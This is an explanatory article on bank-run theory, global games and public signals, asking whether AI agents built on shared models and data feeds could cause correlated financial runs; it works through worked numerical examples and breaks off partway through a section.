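# Correlated AI agents, shared signals and the risk of coordinated financial runs

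## What a run is and why AI agents might cause one

A run occurs when many depositors withdraw money from a bank, or many investors sell their shares in a fund, and each exit gives the others more reason to leave. Runs are common in severe banking crises and can bring down a bank whose loans are sound. Economists and central bankers now ask whether AI agents will make runs more likely, faster or larger. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to act for a person or firm, for example by moving deposits or redeeming fund shares. If many savers hand these decisions to agents that use similar models and read similar news, the agents might all leave the same bank at the same time.

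### Cash on demand, slow assets

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lends most of the money out for years. If the bank suddenly needs cash, a firm that has borrowed to build a factory cannot repay early. The bank must instead sell the loan to another investor, who has little time to examine the borrower and will pay less than the loan is worth. A forced sale at such a discount is called a fire sale. Open-ended funds, which buy back their shares from any investor who asks, have the same problem when they hold property or thinly traded bonds. Investors who leave early get that day's price, and if the fund then sells assets cheaply to pay them, the remaining investors bear the loss.

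*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) gives the standard account of why this arrangement is fragile. The small example that follows illustrates its logic, with a cash reserve and a discount on early sales borrowed from an extension that *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) describes.

Suppose ten people each deposit $100 in a bank. The bank knows that two of them will need their money within the year, but nobody knows which two. It keeps $200 in cash and lends $800. The bank will receive $960 if it holds the loans until the end of the year, but only $600, or 75 cents for each dollar lent, if it sells them earlier. Any depositor may withdraw $100 during the year. Those who wait share whatever the bank has at the end.

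Suppose the eight who can wait do wait. The cash covers the two withdrawals, the loans repay in full, and each of the eight receives $120. None of them would have gained by taking $100 early, so "all stay" is a Nash equilibrium, a pattern in which nobody wants to change their choice given what the others do.

Now suppose that everyone withdraws. The bank can raise $200 plus $600, or $800, against claims of $1,000, so the first eight depositors in the queue get their $100 and the last two get nothing. A depositor who expects this should join the queue, because doing so gives her an eight-in-ten chance of $100, while if she waits the other nine will empty the bank and she will get nothing. "All withdraw" is therefore self-consistent too, even though the loans and borrowers are the same as before.

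The cases in between show where one outcome gives way to the other. If *w* people withdraw, with *w* between two and eight, the bank has to raise 100(*w* − 2) dollars by selling loans that would have repaid 160(*w* − 2). Each person who waits then receives (960 − 160(*w* − 2)) / (10 − *w*). A depositor who can wait faces these choices:

| Others who withdraw | Waiting pays | Withdrawing pays |
|---|---|---|
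| 2 | $120 | $100 |
| 3 | $114 | $100 |
| 4 | $107 | $100 |
| 5 | $96 | $100 |
| 6 | $80 | $100 |
| 7 | $53 | $100 |
| 8 | $0 | $89 on average |
| 9 | $0 | $80 on average |

A depositor is better off waiting unless at least five others withdraw. Two of those five needed the money anyway, so three nervous depositors are enough to make withdrawing the better choice for everyone else.

Diamond used 100 depositors and found that the tipping point was a forecast that 56.25% of them would withdraw. His main example has no fire-sale discount. The bank is fragile because, for every dollar deposited, it promises $1.28 to people who withdraw early, but its assets would raise only $1. In both versions, the danger comes from the gap between what the bank owes on demand and what its assets would raise if sold immediately.

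A bank could close that gap, but then it would be of little use. A saver who made one of these loans herself would get $75 if she had to sell early and $120 if she could wait. The bank pays her $100 if she withdraws early and the same $120 if she waits. Diamond and Dybvig state more generally that a deposit contract that cannot suffer a run provides no liquidity service.

### Strength, signals and guarantees

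The table shows strategic complementarity, meaning that an action becomes more attractive as more people take it. (The incentive to withdraw weakens slightly in the last row, because once the bank is sure to fail, another withdrawal only lengthens the queue.) The bank in the example is solvent, because its assets are worth more than it owes, but illiquid, because it can't turn enough of them into cash without large losses. Its failure harms more than the depositors at the back of the queue, since in Diamond and Dybvig's account a run forces banks to call in loans, which stops productive work that would have paid off.

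The bank's underlying strength is called its fundamental, written θ, and a higher θ means the bank can survive more withdrawals. In the example, θ depends on the quality of the loans. If the loans would repay less than $800, depositors who waited would get less than $100 each even without a panic, so everyone should withdraw regardless of what the others do. If the loans were so good that buyers would immediately pay the full $800 for them, the bank could pay all ten depositors at once, and nobody would need to worry about their place in the queue. Depositors' expectations about each other decide the outcome only when θ is between these two extremes.

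Diamond and Dybvig suggest that a bad earnings report, a run at another bank or a gloomy government forecast could shift depositors' expectations. They add that the trigger need not have anything to do with the bank's condition. These examples are public signals, meaning information that everyone sees and knows that everyone else sees. A private signal is information that only one participant sees, such as what a depositor hears from a friend who works for one of the bank's borrowers. Diamond explained that leaving the good outcome takes a large shift in beliefs, so an unexpected run needs a trigger that nearly all depositors see and believe the others see. A newspaper story can trigger a run even if many readers know the story is wrong, because they may expect other depositors to act on it.

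Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, object that this gives supervisors little to work with. If a run can start from an event that matters only because people think it does, nobody can measure the exposure beforehand or put it into a stress test. But Diamond wrote in his article that a varied set of depositors helps to protect a bank, provided that no single source of information reaches many of them. AI agents could undermine that condition, because a thousand savers with nothing else in common share a source if their agents use the same model and read the same data feed.

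The best-known protection is deposit insurance, a government promise to pay depositors what the bank owes them if the bank cannot. If the government guarantees both the $100 and the $120 in the example, waiting pays more than withdrawing in every row of the table. Depositors who can wait therefore do so, and in this simple case the government never has to pay. But guarantees usually have a limit. Any part of a balance above the limit is an uninsured deposit, and its owner still has reason to withdraw when others do, as customers of Silicon Valley Bank did in March 2023.

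Banks can also suspend withdrawals. If this bank announced that it would pay only four people, anyone who waited would be sure of at least $107, so the announcement alone would prevent the run. But the number of people who really need cash may vary from year to year, and in a year with six, two would go without.

### What an agent does with an account

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) describes agentic systems as AI models that take consequential actions rather than only making predictions. A system with access to a bank account can read the balance, compare interest rates, follow news about the bank and order transfers. If it has access to a portfolio, it can redeem fund shares or sell securities. The owner may approve each step or give a general instruction once and let the system carry it out.

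Two kinds of AI system make such choices in very different ways, and Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, compared them. One kind learns by trial and error. Their example is Q-learning, a method by which an algorithm keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth and corrects it after every round. For a single choice between waiting and withdrawing, the correction is:

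new estimate = old estimate + α × (payoff received − old estimate)

Here α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast the algorithm learns. If α = 0.1 and the algorithm values waiting at $120, one failed bank, with a payoff of zero, lowers that estimate to $108. A second failure lowers it to about $97, and the algorithm now favors withdrawing, which pays $100. This switch comes from the payoffs the algorithm happened to receive, not from a belief about what other depositors think.

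A large language model (LLM) is trained on text and can reason through a described situation to choose an action. It does not need to learn the task by trial and error first. Given a description of the bank, the payment rules and perhaps the news, it reasons about what the other depositors are likely to do and then makes its choice. Anand and colleagues report that LLMs draw on economic theory when they do this. The choice therefore depends on the model's training, the wording of its instructions and the information it receives, and many agents may share all three. Trial-and-error learning of this general type is common in algorithmic trading, while retail investors increasingly turn to LLMs for financial advice.

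### Runs, herding, fire sales and drift

Discussions of AI and finance often use "run" and "herding" for several different events. These events have different causes, so a remedy for one may not work for another.

In a run, a depositor withdraws because she will lose money if others withdraw and she doesn't. She may be quite certain that the bank's loans are good, and she would stay if she were sure everyone else would.

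Herding means following the observed actions of others against one's own information. Suppose a saver has read her bank's financial statements and thinks it is sound, but she sees three people close their accounts, concludes that they must know something, and closes hers. Their exit has changed her opinion of the bank, and she might follow them even if their withdrawals could not affect how much she gets back. Herding can set off a run, but each can occur without the other. Officials sometimes use the word more loosely. RegReport's *Fed top supervisor urges approach of ‘agility, flexibility’ by regulators* (2025) covers a speech in which Michael Barr of the US Federal Reserve warned of "herding behavior" among AI agents, on the grounds that agents told to maximise profit may converge on the same strategies. Agents can converge in this way without observing one another, so this is similarity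 rather than herding in the strict sense.

A common risk rule can cause a fire sale even when investors have no beliefs about what others will do. Suppose fifty funds each sell their bonds once losses reach 10%. A fall in prices pushes a few funds to that limit, their sales lower prices further, and more funds reach it. This resembles a run and feeds on itself, but the funds affect each other through the market price. Reassuring them about each other's intentions would not stop the sales, though changing the rule might.

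The last case is a steady drift of deposits towards better interest rates. Apollo's *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?* uses "bank run" for assistants that move household cash out of checking accounts, which pay 0.1% on average in the United States, into accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5.0%. On $10,000, that raises annual interest from $10 to at least $330. *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) also uses the term for agents that sweep consumers' deposits out of their banks. But drift differs from a run because a saver who moves for a higher rate would move even if every other customer stayed, and deposit insurance gives her no reason to stop. Evidence that agents chase interest rates therefore doesn't by itself show that they will panic. Drift can still hurt a bank badly, since the bank has to replace cheap funding with expensive funding, and it may also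 lower θ, which would leave the bank more exposed to a real run later.

### The worry as a chain of premises

The claim that AI agents could cause runs in the strict sense depends on five premises, none of which implies the next.

1. **Agents decide alike.** Faced with the same situation, agents that serve different people choose the same action more often than those people would have done themselves. The usual reason is that many agents share an underlying model. If ten thousand agents misjudge a bank independently, most of the errors cancel out. An error that comes from a shared model does not cancel, and Nagaraj and Lee argue that adding more agents built on the model leaves this common exposure in place.

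2. **They lean heavily on common signals.** Agents give great weight to information that all of them receive, such as a headline, a share price or a rating, and little to what only one of them knows. The Bank of England raised the case of many agents responding to similar information in its November assessment, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

3. **This makes exit likelier or larger when the bank could have survived.** Similarity alone does not establish this. Ten identical agents in the example would do best if they all stayed, and identical reasoning might lead them to do exactly that. The premise needs some further reason why shared judgement tips towards leaving, or why a false alarm now reaches more accounts. It also concerns only banks that would otherwise have lived. Agents that leave a hopeless bank have simply read it correctly.

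4. **Agents control enough money, fast enough, to matter.** In the ten-person bank, two agents that withdrew by mistake would not start a run, and three would. Speed matters because the 75-cent price assumes a hurried sale. Given a month, the bank might find a better buyer or borrow from the central bank. Barr has warned that agents may move deposits faster than banks can respond, as EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reported.

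5. **Existing protections do not stop it.** Deposit insurance, the suspension of withdrawals, central bank lending and automatic pauses in trading all exist to interrupt runs or forced selling. For the worry to hold, agents must move money that the guarantees do not cover, or move it before anyone can use the other tools. Some of those tools also depend on confidence. Diamond and Dybvig observed that doubt about whether the central bank will lend can itself start a run, whereas deposit insurance commits the government in advance.

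## Theory: how a public signal decides between staying and running

The ten-person bank had two equilibria, and nothing in the example determined which one would occur. Supporting the claim that common signals make runs more likely requires a theory in which information determines whether depositors stay or leave. Economists use global games for this, which are coordination games in which each player sees the fundamental θ with a small private error.

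### Several equilibria when everyone knows θ

In a simple model of a bank run, the bank has a very large number of small depositors, and its strength θ is the largest share of them that can withdraw without the bank failing. A bank with θ = 0.6 fails if more than 60% withdraw. A depositor who stays gives up c, roughly the money she could have taken out, and receives b if the bank survives. Her net gain from staying is b − c if the bank survives and −c if it fails, while her net gain from leaving is always zero. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) uses these payoffs to study a market in which some investors are AI systems.

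Suppose first that θ is common knowledge, so that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. The two extremes from the ten-person example correspond to θ below 0, where the bank fails even if nobody withdraws, and θ above 1, where it survives even if everybody does. Economists call these ranges dominance regions because in each, one action is best whatever the others do. Between 0 and 1, "all stay" and "all withdraw" are both equilibria.

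Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, trace this indeterminacy to two assumptions that theorists had made for convenience. One is that players share exact knowledge of θ. The other is that in equilibrium each player is certain what the others will do. Real depositors have neither certainty, and even slight uncertainty about θ makes them much less certain what other depositors will do.

### How small private errors leave one threshold

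Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed this in 1993 with a two-player game. In Morris and Shin's presentation of it, two firms decide whether to invest, but the same payoffs can describe two large depositors. A depositor who stays receives θ if the other stays too and θ − 1 if the other leaves. Leaving pays zero. If both know that θ is 0.3, then "both stay" and "both leave" are equilibria.

Now suppose each depositor sees θ plus her own error, which has a standard deviation of 0.1, and every value of θ is equally likely beforehand. A depositor whose signal is below 0 expects θ to be negative, so she leaves regardless of what she expects the other depositor to do.

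A depositor with a signal of 0.1 would stay if she were sure the other would stay. But the other depositor's signal has its own error, so there is a 24% chance that it is below 0. In that case the other certainly leaves. Staying is therefore worth at most 0.10 − 0.24 = −0.14 on average, so she leaves too. The same reasoning applies to every signal up to about 0.15.

Both depositors can work this out. A depositor with a signal slightly above 0.15 therefore knows that the other will leave at any signal below 0.15, so she prefers to leave too. This raises the boundary to 0.25, then to 0.31, and it keeps approaching 0.5. The same reasoning works downwards from high signals. A depositor with a signal above 1 stays for certain, so depositors with signals above 0.85 also stay, then those above 0.75, then those above 0.69. The two boundaries meet at 0.5, so the only remaining rule is to stay if the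 signal is above 0.5 and leave if it is below.

Smaller errors make each step shorter, but the boundaries still meet at 0.5. The dominance regions therefore affect what depositors do even when θ is far from both regions and the depositors are almost perfectly informed. The single outcome can still be bad. At θ = 0.3, both depositors will almost certainly leave, although each would gain 0.3 if both stayed.

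With many players there is a shortcut. Morris and Shin show that a player whose signal sits exactly on the threshold should treat the share of others who leave as equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. They call such beliefs Laplacian, after the mathematician who recommended equal odds where one has no reason to prefer any outcome. Under these beliefs a bank of strength θ\* survives with probability θ\*. Staying breaks even when bθ\* = c, which gives

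θ\* = c/b

The run threshold, θ\*, is the value of the fundamental below which the bank fails in equilibrium. A higher θ\* means that stronger banks fail. If a depositor can take out $100 now or receive $120 by waiting, θ\* is 0.83, so only banks that can survive withdrawals by 83% of their depositors are safe. If waiting paid $200, θ\* would fall to 0.5. θ\* does not depend on the accuracy of the private signals.

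Morris and Shin brought the method to finance in 1998, with a model of speculators deciding whether to attack a fixed exchange rate. Suppose a devaluation would earn them 10 cents on each dollar's worth of currency sold, and selling costs 4 cents. At the threshold the Laplacian chance of success must be 40%, so the currency falls whenever an attack by fewer than 60% of the speculators would break it. (The 1998 paper misstated the general condition, and Frank Heinemann corrected it in 2000.) Extra foreign reserves raise the share of speculators needed. Morris and Shin point out that when private errors are very small, the extra reserves prevent attacks purely by changing what speculators expect of one another, and the central bank never has to spend them.

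### Why banks needed a new proof

The elimination argument assumes strategic complementarity at every point, meaning that each depositor's incentive to run always grows as more depositors run. In real bank runs, this stops being true once the bank is sure to fail, as the queue at the ten-person bank showed. The incentive to run is strongest when the bank is just about to fail, and it declines as more depositors run after that.

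Goldstein and Pauzner (2005), in *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, solved the problem for a version of Diamond and Dybvig's bank. They noticed that complementarity still holds as long as staying is better than leaving, because each extra withdrawal then reduces the advantage of staying. Once that advantage turns negative, further withdrawals never make it positive again.

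Their proof that a threshold rule is an equilibrium uses this single change of sign. A depositor knows that θ lies in a narrow window around her signal. Staying pays more at the top of the window, where the bank is stronger and fewer others leave, and leaving pays more at the bottom. For a depositor whose signal is exactly at the threshold, the two parts balance. If her signal were slightly lower, the window would lose some values at the top and gain some at the bottom, so she would run. Ruling out every other kind of equilibrium requires the stronger property that complementarity holds wherever staying pays more. The proof also requires signal errors to be uniformly distributed, meaning that every error within the permitted range is equally likely.

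Goldstein and Pauzner also had to add a region in which depositors stay no matter what, because an ordinary bank may not have one. They assumed that when θ is extremely high, the bank's investments also pay off early. Alternatively, an outside buyer who knows the bank is a bargain might step in. They considered such a buyer plausible for a single bank, but less so if the model represents the whole world economy and every source of cash is already exhausted.

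The result reconciles two older views of bank runs. One group of economists had found in the historical record that runs happen when fundamentals are poor, and in the model the bank fails only when θ is below θ\*. The other group saw runs as panics, and most runs in the model are panics too. When θ lies between the lower dominance region and θ\*, depositors run but would have stayed if they had expected the others to stay. Promising a higher payment for early withdrawal raises θ\*, both because leaving pays more and because each depositor knows that it pays the others more. The best contract in the model therefore offers depositors less protection against a sudden need for cash than Diamond and Dybvig's would.

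The payoffs c and b avoid the difficulty with the queue because they make the payoff from leaving always the same. This makes the algebra much shorter, and this simpler version is enough to show what a public signal does.

### Adding a public signal

So far each depositor has had only her own information. Now all depositors also see a public signal y, such as a credit rating or a headline about the bank, which equals θ plus an error common to everyone. The precision of the public signal is α, and the precision of each private signal x is β. (This α is not the learning rate in the Q-learning formula.) Errors are normally distributed, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The three-step derivation adapts the one in Angeletos (2004), *Morris-Shin and Global Games*, to the payoffs above.

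The first step finds the bank that only just fails. If depositors leave whenever their private signal is below some cutoff x\*, the share who leave a bank of strength θ is Φ(√β(x\* − θ)). The bank is on the edge when this share equals its strength:

Φ(√β(x\* − θ\*)) = θ\*, so x\* = θ\* + Φ⁻¹(θ\*)/√β

The second step finds the depositor who is indifferent. She combines her two signals in proportion to their precision, which gives an estimate of θ equal to (αy + βx\*)/(α + β), with precision α + β. She is indifferent if the probability of survival multiplied by b equals c:

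Φ(√(α + β) · [(αy + βx\*)/(α + β) − θ\*]) = c/b

Substituting x\* from the first step into the second and rearranging gives one equation for the run threshold:

**Φ⁻¹(θ\*) − (α/√β)θ\* = √(1 + α/β) · Φ⁻¹(c/b) − (α/√β)y**

Without a public signal, α is zero and the equation reduces to θ\* = c/b, as before. A public signal makes θ\* depend on y. Bad news raises the threshold, so a bank can fail because of what depositors read about it, even though its strength has not changed.

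The number of solutions depends on how the equation's left side changes with θ\*. As θ\* increases, the term Φ⁻¹(θ\*) rises. Its slope is smallest at θ\* = 0.5, where it equals √(2π), or about 2.51. The other term falls with slope α/√β. If α/√β is at most √(2π), the left side never falls, so the equation has exactly one solution for every value of y. If α/√β is larger, the left side rises, falls and rises again, and the equation has three solutions for some values of y. Morris and Shin first published the condition for a single solution in a 1999 working paper on the pricing of debt. Angeletos's notes also show that when this condition holds, step-by-step elimination rules out every other kind of equilibrium.

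In this example, c/b = 0.5 and β = 100, so private signals have a standard error of 0.1. The c/b term is zero because Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0. The table gives the run threshold for neutral news (y = 0.5) and slightly bad news (y = 0.4).

| Public precision α | α/√β | θ\* if y = 0.5 | θ\* if y = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 1.6 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 25 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
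| 36 | 3.6 | 0.05, 0.50 or 0.95 | 0.98 |

At α = 16 the public signal has a standard error of 0.25, two and a half times that of a private signal. A depositor who only wanted to estimate θ would give the public signal a weight of 16/116, or 14%. A fall in y from 0.5 to 0.4 would therefore lower her estimate by only about 0.014, but it raises the run threshold by 0.16.

If a bank's true strength θ is 0.6 and the public signal y is 0.5, about 16% of depositors receive private signals bad enough to make them leave, and the bank survives easily. If y is 0.4, about 85% leave and the bank fails. The public signal is so imprecise that neither value would be a surprising error. Good news can also prevent a failure. If y is 0.6, the threshold falls to 0.34, and a bank with θ = 0.4 that would have failed on neutral news survives. A public signal therefore makes the outcome depend more heavily on the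 news, which can mean more runs or fewer, depending on whether the news is bad or good.

Several equilibria become possible when α is above about 25. At α = 36, they exist when y is between about 0.43 and 0.57. Depositors who see neutral news might then bring down almost every bank or almost none, depending on what they expect each other to do, so the indeterminacy that private errors had removed returns. At the same precision, clearly bad news still has only one outcome, and nearly every bank fails at y = 0.4.

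The condition compares α with the square root of β, so a public signal can be much less precise than the private ones and still strongly affect whether depositors run. If β is 100, multiple equilibria require a public precision of only a quarter of the private precision. If β is 10,000, they require only 2.5%. A relatively imprecise public signal can also have a large effect while the equilibrium is still unique. With β = 10,000 and α = 160, the ratio α/√β is again 1.6, and bad news again raises θ\* from 0.50 to 0.66, although the public signal now makes up less than 2% of a depositor's estimate of θ. The headline affects her decision mostly through her beliefs about other depositors. Near the threshold, she has to guess whether they received slightly better or slightly worse signals than she did, and the headline shifts that guess.

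### Rational overweighting of public news

In the run game a depositor can only stay or leave, which hides how much weight she puts on each signal. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, made that weight visible with a game in which players choose a number. Each player wants her number to be close to θ and also close to the numbers that others choose. The value of matching others is r, between 0 and 1, and the value of matching θ is 1 − r. Her best choice is

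(1 − r) × her estimate of θ + r × her estimate of the average choice

Suppose the public and private signals are equally precise, the public signal is 0.4, and one player's private signal is 0.6. Her estimate of θ is 0.5, so she expects the other players' private signals to centre on 0.5. They will also average their private signals with the public 0.4, so she expects their average estimate to be 0.45. Her estimate of what others believe about the average estimate is 0.425. Each further round of guessing halves the distance to the public signal, because it is the only information she knows everyone has.

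Adding up all the rounds gives the weight that each player puts on the public signal in equilibrium:

α / (α + β(1 − r))

A player who only wanted to estimate θ would give the public signal a weight of α/(α + β), which is 0.5 when α = β. If r = 0.8 and α still equals β, the equilibrium weight is 0.83. The player in the example therefore chooses about 0.43, although her estimate of θ is 0.5.

She would do worse if she gave the signal only the weight its accuracy justifies, so her response is not a misreading. A depositor or an AI agent that responds to a headline more strongly than its accuracy justifies may likewise be reasoning well about a situation in which other people's choices matter. To show that the response is a mistake, an experiment would have to compare it with the equilibrium weight, or test the depositor or agent where other people's choices don't affect the payoff.

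Morris and Shin's survey of global games provides some real-world evidence, though they describe much of it as anecdotal. Financial markets react strongly to central bank announcements that merely restate known policy. Conference calls with hundreds of participants move markets more than private briefings with the same content. They also cite a statistical test by Michael Chwe, who studied Super Bowl advertising, which has an unusually high price per viewer. Chwe found that the companies that paid this price sold goods people prefer to buy when others buy them too, such as computers that share software or brands of beer. Batteries, which nobody needs to coordinate on, did not fit the pattern.

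### When public information does harm

The more contested part of the 2002 paper concerned welfare. Because all players lean on the public signal, its error enters everyone's choice and pulls the whole group away from θ. Morris and Shin showed that a more precise public signal can therefore leave society worse off, and they advised central banks to weigh the benefits of prompt disclosure against the damage from noisy figures. In the model, greater public precision does harm if

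α/β < (2r − 1)(1 − r)

Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted the mathematics but rejected the conclusion, arguing that the model favours transparency. The right side of the inequality is never more than 1/8, reached at r = 0.75, so a public signal can do harm only if it has less than an eighth of the precision of each individual's private information. Svensson thought that extremely unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on data and analysis than any private firm, and he cited evidence that the Federal Reserve forecasts better than the private sector. He also found that having the signal is better than having none whenever α is greater than β(2r − 1), which is always true if public and private information are equally precise.

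Morris, Shin and Tong accepted Svensson's conclusions in *Social Value of Public Information* (2006), a reply printed with his comment, but raised two other points. First, if r is close to 1, a public signal must be nearly as precise as private information to be worth having. At r = 0.95, it needs 90% of the private precision. Second, they questioned the assumption that private errors are independent. When a mistaken conventional wisdom has already spread, private signals contain the same mistake, and a central bank may do better to publish a less precise estimate that is free of it. Svensson had seen their example and replied that full disclosure still helped under parameter values he considered sensible. James and Lawler (2007) later found that, in a version of the model where the central bank can also act on its information directly through policy, publishing that information is always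 undesirable.

Svensson used the same formula for the equilibrium weight, and the disagreement is over whether the resulting errors outweigh the benefit of better information. Neither side's conclusion applies directly to bank runs. Welfare in the 2002 model depends only on how far choices are from θ, because the rewards for matching others cancel out across the group. In a run, the failure of a solvent bank is a loss in its own right. The run model also has a tipping point, which the number-choosing game lacks, so a small public error can have a large effect.

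### Prices and withdrawals as public signals

The model so far takes the precision of the public signal as given. But some of the most closely watched signals about a bank, such as its share price, come from the actions of people with private information. Angeletos and Werning's *Crises and Prices* (2006) adds a financial market to the run model. People first trade an asset whose value depends on θ, then see its price and decide whether to run.

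Traders with more accurate private information trade on it more aggressively, so the price reflects θ more and random changes in supply less. In the paper's main model, the precision of the price as a signal rises with the square of private precision. This reverses the earlier result, in which the precision of the public signal was fixed and better private information helped keep the equilibrium unique by lowering α/√β. When the public signal is a price, α grows faster than √β, so better private information eventually brings back multiple equilibria.

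In the earlier example, β = 100 and α = 16, so α/√β is 1.6. If private precision β doubles to 200 and the public signal is a fixed rating, the ratio drops to 1.1. If the signal is a market price, α quadruples to 64 and the ratio rises to 4.5, well above the limit of 2.51. In that case, the ratio passes the limit when β reaches about 135.

Angeletos and Werning found much the same when depositors see a noisy report of how many others are withdrawing, such as news coverage of a queue. When depositors know more about the bank, their decisions reveal more about it, so reports of those decisions become a better guide to what everyone else will do. In this version, people respond to choices that others are making at the same moment. Angeletos and Werning treated this as a simplification of decisions made in sequence, and they obtained similar results from a model in which some depositors act early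 and others watch them.

Less noise in the price can make the outcome more sensitive to random disturbances in the market even when there is only one equilibrium. If the asset's value depends on whether people run, there can also be several equilibrium prices, because a low price encourages a run that justifies the low price. How far the argument holds depends on the market. If the asset is only loosely related to the bank's strength, some noise always remains in the price, and very accurate private information restores a single equilibrium.

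### How far to trust the numbers

Unlike Diamond and Dybvig's model, a global game can give the probability of a run in advance. Rajan and Ruaño consider this real progress but argue that the probability is only as credible as the model's assumptions about information. The modeller has to decide what depositors see, how accurate it is, and what each depositor knows about what the others have seen. In a modern run, information comes through official statements, private chats and social media, and the run itself produces some of it. They doubt that anyone can specify and check one signal structure that holds across banks and crises, and they warn that small errors in it can change the result.

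The table above supports them. An analyst who put α at 16 would conclude that slightly bad news endangers banks with a strength below 0.66. At 25 the figure would be 0.89, and at 36 the analyst would get three different answers even for neutral news. Models also differ in what the signals are about. In Goldstein and Pauzner's model, depositors learn about the chance that long-term investments will pay off, while in *Optimal Bank Regulation in the Presence of Credit and Run Risk* they learn what the bank's loans would fetch if it called them in early. In *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2007) themselves listed among the criticisms of the approach that perhaps nobody knows what these noisy signals are in real life.

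This objection weakens forecasts much more than comparisons. An analyst needs values for α, β and c/b, which nobody can readily observe, to predict that a given bank has a 3% chance of a run next year. She needs only the form of the equation to predict that depositors will respond more sharply to the same headline if it becomes more precise relative to their private information. That prediction still assumes that depositors' private errors are independent, so that they cancel out across a large crowd.

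## Theory: what changes when agents share a model and a data feed

AI agents that run on the same model and read the same data feed will make some of the same mistakes. If the agents know that they share an assessment of a bank, that assessment works as a public signal and can make several equilibria possible. Otherwise, the only effect is that their shared mistakes don't average out.

### Splitting the error in two

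Suppose each agent's reading of a bank's strength is θ + s + u. The shared error s is the same for every agent and might come from a flaw in the model or a wrong figure in the data feed. The individual error u differs between agents, for instance because their owners gave them different documents. The total error has variance σ², and a fraction ρ of that variance comes from s. This ρ is also the correlation between any two agents' errors. The average error of N agents then has the variance

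σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

Adding agents shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves ρσ² unchanged as a floor. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) derives the same floor for LLM traders. It shows that a more capable model can raise or lower the floor, because better reasoning may lower σ² while similar training raises ρ. If σ falls from 0.10 to 0.08 and ρ rises from 0.3 to 0.6, every agent becomes more accurate, but the floor rises from 0.0030 to 0.0038.

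The formula also gives the number of independent agents whose average would be equally accurate. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. In this case the effective number is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

| ρ | 10 agents | 1,000 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
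| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

With ρ = 0.5, a thousand agents are equivalent to about two independent ones. That value is plausible, since Ross and colleagues measured a variance floor across seven different LLMs of roughly half the single-model variance.

### A sound bank that everyone misreads

For example, a bank with θ = 0.6 fails if more than 60% of its deposits leave. A very large number of agents hold the deposits. Each agent withdraws if its reading of θ is below a fixed cutoff of 0.5, and the total error in each reading has a standard deviation of 0.1.

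With independent errors, about 16% of the agents leave, as in the earlier example with neutral news, and the bank survives every time. If the whole error is common, all the agents have the same reading. That reading has a 16% chance of being below 0.5, in which case everyone leaves and the bank fails. If half the variance is common, s and u each have a standard deviation of 0.071. More than 60% of the readings are below 0.5 whenever s is below about −0.118, which happens about 5% of the time.

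On average, 16% of the agents leave in all three cases. When agents share an error, their mistaken exits happen together in rarer, larger events, but the average number stays the same. Testing the agents one at a time would not reveal this difference, because each agent's error rate is the same in every case.

The chance of failure depends heavily on how strong the bank is:

| Strength θ | Average share that leaves | Fails if errors are independent | Fails if half the variance is common | Fails if all of it is common |
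|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 84% | always | 95% | 84% |
| 0.55 | 31% | never | 20% | 31% |
| 0.60 | 16% | never | 5% | 16% |
| 0.70 | 2% | never | 0.04% | 2% |

In the first row, shared error sometimes helps a weak bank survive when independent depositors would certainly have abandoned it, because all the agents are too optimistic at once. Shared error therefore makes failure depend more on luck. It raises the total number of failures only if more banks sit just above the cutoff than just below it. That seems likely in normal times, when most banks are sound, but the last row suggests that shared error adds little risk for banks with a comfortable margin.

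The effective number of agents is a poor guide to this danger. With ρ = 0.1, the shared error has a standard deviation of only 0.032, and the bank with θ = 0.6 fails about four times in 100,000, even though a thousand agents count as about ten. The size of the shared error matters only relative to the bank's margin above the cutoff.

The correlation between agents' errors doesn't determine the bank's risk of failure by itself, either. Suppose half the deposits rely on one model and half on another, with errors that are identical within each half and independent between the halves. The average correlation between two agents is again about 0.5. But if only one model is wrong about the bank, only half the deposits leave, and the bank can survive. It fails only if both models are wrong, which happens 2.5% of the time, compared with 5% before.

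Agents may also hold only part of the deposits. If people with independent errors hold the rest, 16% of those people leave anyway. The agents' shared model could then bring down the bank by itself only if the agents held at least about 52% of the deposits. That threshold would be lower if people saw the agents leave and followed.

Nagaraj and Lee analyze what happens when agents respond to each other. Their theory covers any kind of harmful action by a group of agents built on one model, and it measures risk by the average loss in the worst cases. If agents defer to their peers, a multiplier raises the floor on risk that the shared model creates. If they defer more under stress, the group acquires a common factor even without a common shock. Suppose each agent adds half of the others' average pessimism to its own. An initial shared pessimism of s then grows to m = s + 0.5m, which gives m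 = 2s. In the example with half the variance in common, this doubling raises the bank's chance of failure from 5% to about 20%. Nagaraj and Lee describe their own parameters as illustrative, so their results explain how the risk builds up but don't establish its size.

The shared error may also be largest in a crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI is good at finding patterns in past data but that every financial crisis differs in its details, so AI is least reliable when the decision matters most. They call this AI wrong-way risk. If they are right, estimates of σ or ρ from a calm year will be too low for a crisis.

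### What changes when agents know they are alike

If an agent can tell which part of its evidence came from the common feed, it can treat that part as a public signal. Several equilibria then become possible once the signal is precise enough relative to the agents' private information.

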